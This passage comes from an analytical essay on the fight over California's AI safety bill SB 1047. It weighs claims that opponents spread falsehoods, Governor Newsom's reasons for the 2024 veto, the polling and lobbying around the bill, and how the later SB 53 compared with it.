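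By September, Hashim had dropped his earlier "perhaps". In their joint article, he and Lovely wrote that a16z's claims were "laundered through other, more reputable people" until others repeated them as fact. They traced the claims from a16z to Li and the members of Congress, then to Pelosi, and finally to OpenAI.

The later steps are well documented, because Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members. The first step is an inference, and Li could have got the shutdown claim from the founders' letter or from other open-source developers. The error about NIST guidance that Hashim and Lovely found in the congressional letter does not appear in a16z's August letter. Politicians may also have had other motives. Astral Codex Ten passed on an unproven theory that Pelosi saw Wiener as her daughter's rival to succeed her in Congress. It also called a16z's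 campaign dishonest, but doubted that the firm was the most politically influential opponent.

Opponents used the same method against the bill's supporters. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, had responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things." Hashim had once worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so Tan could have said the same about him. Knowing who funds or employs someone on either side doesn't settle whether their claims about the bill are true.

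### Mowshowitz sorted the objections

In his guide, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the objections one at a time, labeling some as false, some as moot because the bill had changed, and others simply as objections, which he treated as open to argument. Many people worried that the state could lower the $100 million threshold, which the bill ruled out. In an informal survey he mentioned, only about a quarter of people were confident that the state could not do this.

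He dismissed the idea that the bill favoured big companies over small ones, because it applied to the big ones and Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. He also offered to bet that startups would not leave California. He pointed out that if the law stopped a company from releasing an open-weight model, startups in Texas would lose access to it too.

He took the cost of annual audits more seriously. He cited a prediction market of his own that gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000, or half a percent of a $100 million training run. But he admitted that few people had traded on it, so it was little more than an informed guess.

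He agreed that the bill might stop some open-weight releases, but only if a model created a serious new danger and its developer could not take reasonable care to reduce it. In that case, he thought the developer should not release the model. This answers the claim that the bill banned open models, though he acknowledged that it would not persuade someone who thinks the benefits of openness are worth that risk.

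The weakness of his method was that he tested every claim against the newest text of the bill. He called the shutdown claim "pure misunderstanding or fabrication" and said anyone who made it was "either misinformed or lying". But he was quoting a corrected definition that the legislature had published only the day before, so the claim belonged at least partly in his category of moot claims.

### The critics they respected

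In February, Mowshowitz and Ball disagreed about the bill without accusing each other of bad faith. The bill as introduced gave Ball good reason to worry about new open-source models. Before releasing a covered model without the exemption, a developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the model, or any version derived from it, to cause a critical harm. To get the exemption, the developer had to account for what outside experts might get the model to do by modifying it. Both requirements are hard to meet once anyone can download the weights.

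Mowshowitz expected a much smaller effect than Ball did, because he thought the bill would cover few models and the exemption would be easy to get. He was probably right about 2024. But the performance test would have covered more models as training became cheaper, so Ball's reading would have become more plausible each year.

Mowshowitz continued to take Ball seriously. When Ball warned that summer about AB 3211, a separate California bill aimed at deepfakes, Mowshowitz checked the text and agreed with him. His guide to SB 1047 also lists what he considered good reasons to oppose that bill, such as disbelief in catastrophic risk or a principled objection to nearly all regulation. He put Ball's main reason, that it was too early to legislate, among the objections instead, and replied that with exponential growth one can only act too early or too late.

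Hashim and Lovely named Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee as good-faith critics, and Hashim had earlier recommended an essay by Lee as an "unusually thoughtful critique" of arguments about AI risk. But their article mentioned the two men in only one sentence, near the end, and did not explain their objections to the bill. Its readers would have learned much more from it about the worst arguments against SB 1047 than about the best ones.

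### False statements and lies

To lie, a speaker must know that the statement is false. Hashim and Lovely accused a16z of "outright lies", and Mowshowitz wrote that a16z and Meta had led a campaign to "knowingly spread false information". The Nation (2024) had also accused some tech leaders of "blatantly misleading the public".

There is some evidence for the charge. Wiener corrected a16z in his letter of 1 July. In a letter a month later, the firm's chief legal officer quoted the sentence saying that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, so the firm knew about it by then. He also falsely claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, although he had the definitions in front of him.

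Hashim and Lovely also noted that in 2023 a16z had told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models work, had been "resolved". Casado later retracted the claim but left it pinned to the top of his Twitter page. This is a good reason to distrust the firm, but it does not show what anyone there believed about SB 1047.

The evidence does not prove that opponents lied about the bill itself. Hashim and Lovely did not date a16z's claim that developers must "prove" safety, so their article does not show whether the firm repeated it after being corrected. a16z did not answer their request for comment. Lawyers often argue for strained readings of a law, and the firm's reading of the shutdown clause identified a real flaw. In his guide, Mowshowitz quoted no statement by Meta to support his accusation, and he accepted that many of the people repeating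 false claims were "genuinely confused". By August, a16z had at least been careless with the truth about who the bill covered. Proving that it lied would have required evidence of what its partners knew, such as internal messages or a claim repeated after they had admitted it was wrong.

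## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what did each writer conclude?

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated AI models by their size, regardless of how people would use them. Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought this was an excuse, and Newsom supported their view a year later by signing a law with the same computing threshold. His real motive is harder to establish. Hashim blamed donors, lobbyists and ambition. Mowshowitz listed several possible motives without choosing between them, which fits the evidence better.

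### The last month

Newsom had until 30 September to decide. Hashim reported in a 27 September briefing that more than 125 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda and J.J. Abrams, had urged him to sign, as had Bill de Blasio, a former mayor of New York. The National Venture Capital Association (2024) wrote on 12 September to ask for a veto, and Hashim's 20 September briefing cited a Pluribus News report that lobbying against the bill had cost more than $5 million. Such sums are hard to tie to one bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) put Facebook's and Google's combined lobbying in the first half of the year at nearly $800,000, but that also covered dozens of other policies.

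On 17 September Newsom spoke at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom said he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he also said that he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and that he did not want California to lose its dominance of the industry. On the prediction market Polymarket, the bill's chances fell from 46 percent to 20 percent that day. Hashim called the remark the strongest signal yet of a veto.

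Days before the veto, Newsom still presented himself as undecided, saying that a bill like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, the lobbying mattered a great deal.

### The veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a model's cost and computing power are poor guides to its danger. He warned that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted the rules to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. On this view, a small model that helps run an electrical grid deserves more attention than a huge one that answers customers' questions.

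Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and thought that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. On the day of the veto, he announced that Fei-Fei Li and two other academics, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help the state work out the rules.

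Neither writer believed what the veto message said about small models. In his next briefing, Hashim wrote that it "makes no sense" and was clearly not the reason for the veto. Mowshowitz answered the message paragraph by paragraph in a post on 1 October. He thought Newsom would obviously not have been more likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold, or none, since opponents had spent months complaining about the burden on small companies.

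There is stronger evidence for their suspicion than either writer gave. If Newsom thought the bill covered too little, he could have asked Wiener to extend it. But Wiener told KQED, for *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature. Newsom did negotiate over other bills. When he vetoed one on driverless trucks that same weekend, he said he had offered its backers several amendments.

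Mowshowitz also accused Newsom of contradicting himself by first worrying about a chilling effect on "the little guy" and then objecting that the bill left the little guy alone. The accusation was unfair, because Newsom had spoken of the open-source community, and many open-source developers build on models that large companies release. He could consistently think that the bill would discourage those releases and also miss dangerous small models. Mowshowitz accepted that Newsom's central point, that the law should restrict particular uses of AI and not the development of models, was a real position, but he thought it was wrong.

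Dean Ball was the only person Mowshowitz found who thought Newsom was sincere, and Ball meant only that Newsom really wanted to regulate AI further. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, Ball pointed out that Newsom, by his own count, had signed 17 other AI bills that session. Ball thought the veto was wise for a different reason. In his view, the bill tried to do too much at once, and the public had debated only its liability rules, while a major provision such as the identity checks on cloud customers went almost undiscussed.

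### Donors, ambition or conviction

In his essay on the veto, Hashim wrote that Newsom had "caved to pressure from Silicon Valley's elite". He named Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor who had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, and Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's whom a16z had hired as a lobbyist. Hashim argued that Newsom had a presidential run in mind and was unwilling to risk alienating such people.

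The Los Angeles Times listed Conway among the technology executives and investors who had each given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign to defeat a recall attempt. In Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, White and Korte (2024) reported that opponents of the bill had hired prominent lobbying firms, some led by people with ties to the governor. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told them that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president.

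None of this shows what Conway or Kinney said to Newsom, or that it changed his mind. Conway's motive is also unclear. By Hashim's account, he owned stakes in companies on both sides, OpenAI and Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten put him at the top of its list of people to whom Newsom owed favours, but could not fully explain why he cared. Ambition may not explain the veto either, because Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate for president that September and KQED presumed that Newsom's own hopes were on hold.

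Newsom may also have needed little persuading. He had been friendly with technology founders since his years in San Francisco politics, and in 2013 he published a book about how government should catch up with technology. He had already vetoed a bill on driverless trucks. California's budget depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and White and Korte wrote that the tech industry's booms and busts had swung the state from a huge surplus to a deficit. A governor who has to balance that budget has reason to protect AI companies even if no donor lobbies him. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that officials who could not predict the bill's effects may have found a veto safer.

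Newsom sometimes sided against the industry. That year he signed a law restricting "addictive" social media feeds for children, over the objections of a trade group whose members include Google and Meta.

Mowshowitz wrote that Newsom vetoed the bill for one or more of three reasons: he worried about the effect on industry, industry lobbied successfully, or he did what he thought would help him become president. The first two overlap, since lobbying can succeed by convincing a governor that a bill will do harm. Later in the post Mowshowitz was less careful, taking Li's appointment as a sign that "a16z did get to Newsom in the end". Li did have a link to a16z, but Newsom already knew her and could have chosen her without the firm's help.

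### What voters and investors thought

The bill was popular in polls. An earlier survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours regulation, had found the same figures as the poll Hashim reported in July. Critics suspected that the wording had caused the result, so AIPI asked Ball, an opponent of the bill, to help write a more neutral version, which also varied the order of the arguments for and against. This time 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, almost the same margin as before. Majorities of Democrats (68 percent), independents (58 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) supported it.

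This is good evidence that slanted wording had not created the support, but it does not show that the support was strong. Mowshowitz accepted that most voters had thought little about the bill and did not much care, and a governor can safely ignore a majority that will have forgotten the issue by the next election. Hashim gave the polls more weight. He cited one suggesting that voters would hold Newsom personally responsible for a future AI catastrophe, and added that they would be right to. But people are not good at predicting whom they will blame for a disaster they have never imagined.

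Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the veto for a Sunday when the San Francisco 49ers were playing, so that few people would notice. Mowshowitz agreed, and took the timing as a sign that Newsom knew the bill was popular. But the deadline was the next day, so the date does not prove much.

Mowshowitz also looked at share prices. He reasoned that if SB 1047 threatened AI development, shares of companies like Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for training AI, should have risen when the bill's chances fell. He saw no substantial movement on 17 September or on the Monday after the veto. He noted that a hurricane complicated the second date, because it had just hit Spruce Pine, a North Carolina town that supplies quartz for making chips.

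Mowshowitz's stock-price test counts against the claim that SB 1047 would have crippled the industry, but it can't rule out milder harms. If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 20 percent, a 26-point drop in the bill's chances should have lifted the shares by about 5 percent, and people would have noticed. If the law would have cut it by 2 percent, the rise would have been about half a percent, which is easily lost among a day's ordinary movements. The test also doesn't cover most startups and open-source developers, the groups opponents said they were most worried about, because they have no public shares.

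### What to do next

Hashim thought the veto was about power, and concluded that Silicon Valley and its investors retained huge influence over the Democratic Party. Scientists, AI workers, actors and unions had joined activists in supporting the bill, and it still failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised the White House and other governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and Hashim wrote that SB 1047 would "have simply made these promises binding", though the bill also required audits and customer checks, among other things. He said almost nothing about what the next bill should contain.

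Mowshowitz's main concern was use-based regulation. He took Newsom's message to mean that California would now turn to it, and he thought this would be worse for nearly everyone, including those celebrating the veto. Unlike SB 1047, such rules would reach small companies and academics, because they would apply to anyone who used AI in a listed way. He expected the list to keep growing, as he thought it had under the European Union's AI Act. Ball shared this fear and gave an example from California, where companies that wanted state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI. Mowshowitz also pointed to AB 2013, which Newsom had just signed. It requires developers to publish information about their training data, and it has no size threshold, so someone who modifies an open model may have to comply.

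He thought use-based rules would also fail to prevent a catastrophe. A capable general model has many uses, and nobody can police all of them if its weights are open. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's models for terrorism, where a use-based law would have to rely on al-Qaeda to obey California's regulations. The journalist Timothy Lee defended use-based rules, arguing that safety "is not a model property" because a model's danger depends on who uses it and for what. Lee is right about some harms. If an employer uses AI to screen job applicants unfairly, the employer is in a better position than the developer to notice and stop it. But for a biological weapon, the developer may be the only party both able and willing to prevent the harm, and SB 1047 was about this kind of case. Hashim agreed, in a single sentence, that rules on uses would struggle with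 catastrophic risks.

The two men differed more over allies. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had asked whether people worried about catastrophe should now join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one enormous AI bill. Ball urged them not to. He noted that some of the actors who supported SB 1047 dismissed catastrophic risk altogether, and he thought they liked the bill because they disliked AI. Mowshowitz said he was "110% with Dean Ball". He would accept stricter rules on deepfakes or copyright than he would have chosen, in exchange for what he wanted on catastrophic risk. But he would not back a bill for being destructive, as opponents had falsely accused SB 1047's supporters of doing. Most people in AI safety, he wrote, were optimists about technology and fairly libertarian, so they had a chance to agree on something with the more reasonable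 opponents of the bill. He expected that chance to disappear as AI became a bigger political issue.

Hashim counted the actors and unions among the bill's strengths, while Mowshowitz feared what such allies would want next time. A coalition that can pass a law usually has some say over what is in it, and Hashim did not address this in his essay.

### SB 53 and the forecasts

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told Politico that she doubted Newsom's expert group would produce anything meaningful, because he had put an outspoken opponent of SB 1047 in charge. The group's June 2025 report showed that she was too pessimistic. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found that the report's recommendations "mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed", though they barely addressed legal liability.

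Wiener wrote a new bill along those lines, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the experts' report "a roadmap". The table compares the new law with SB 1047, using Transformer's account and the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

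| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Money threshold | $100 million spent on training | $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | If the developer failed to take reasonable care | No new liability |
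| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

Newsom's veto message objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size, ignored how they were used, and left out small models. Awkwardly for him, SB 53 does all of this too. As MultiState (2025) pointed out, it places its duties on the developers of AI models and not on the businesses that deploy them. SB 53's largest changes from SB 1047 were dropping the audits and the liability rules that the industry had fought hardest. That suggests Newsom's real objection in 2024 was to the burden on companies, whether he had reached that view himself or heard it from lobbyists.

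Hashim had written that SB 1047 was "the only viable path to AI regulation in the near term". Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later proved him wrong, unless he meant only laws with liability attached. He was right that Congress would not act first, and Newsom cited the lack of a federal framework in his signing message as a reason for California to lead. Before the signing, *SB 53 might actually pass* noted reports that Conway was helping to fund Newsom's campaign to redraw the state's congressional districts, and warned that Newsom could still cave. Newsom's decision to sign did not clearly test the donor theory, because SB 53 was weaker and companies had opposed it more quietly. Transformer still held that Newsom had "buckled under industry pressure" in 2024. That verdict may not have been Hashim's own, since Transformer had other writers by then and that week's briefing mentions "Shakeel"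 in the third person.

In his post on the veto, Mowshowitz repeated his forecast that a lighter-touch bill was unlikely to follow. The later SB 53 is much lighter. It kept the requirement he had valued most in SB 1047, that companies publish and follow safety plans, but dropped much of what would have allowed others to check that they do. According to Transformer, catching a company that broke the rules would depend almost entirely on an insider reporting it.

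His warning about use-based rules was that things would get ugly if California did not return to regulating the largest models. He had allowed that it might, and it did. In 2025 the state also passed narrower laws on companion chatbots, labelling of AI-generated media and liability for what autonomous systems do (Mithani, 2025, *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*). These laws added obligations but fell well short of the European system he had feared. His fear was reasonable. Colorado had passed a broad law before the veto, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that welcomed the veto, warned that many states were copying Colorado's approach and that compulsory impact assessments would be expensive.

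Ball's forecasts held up best. He had taken Newsom at his word about regulating AI later, and had suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, which is close to what Wiener did. In early September 2025 he told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of the month, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

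New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act. MultiState suggested that matching rules in the two states would be harder for the federal government to override. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.
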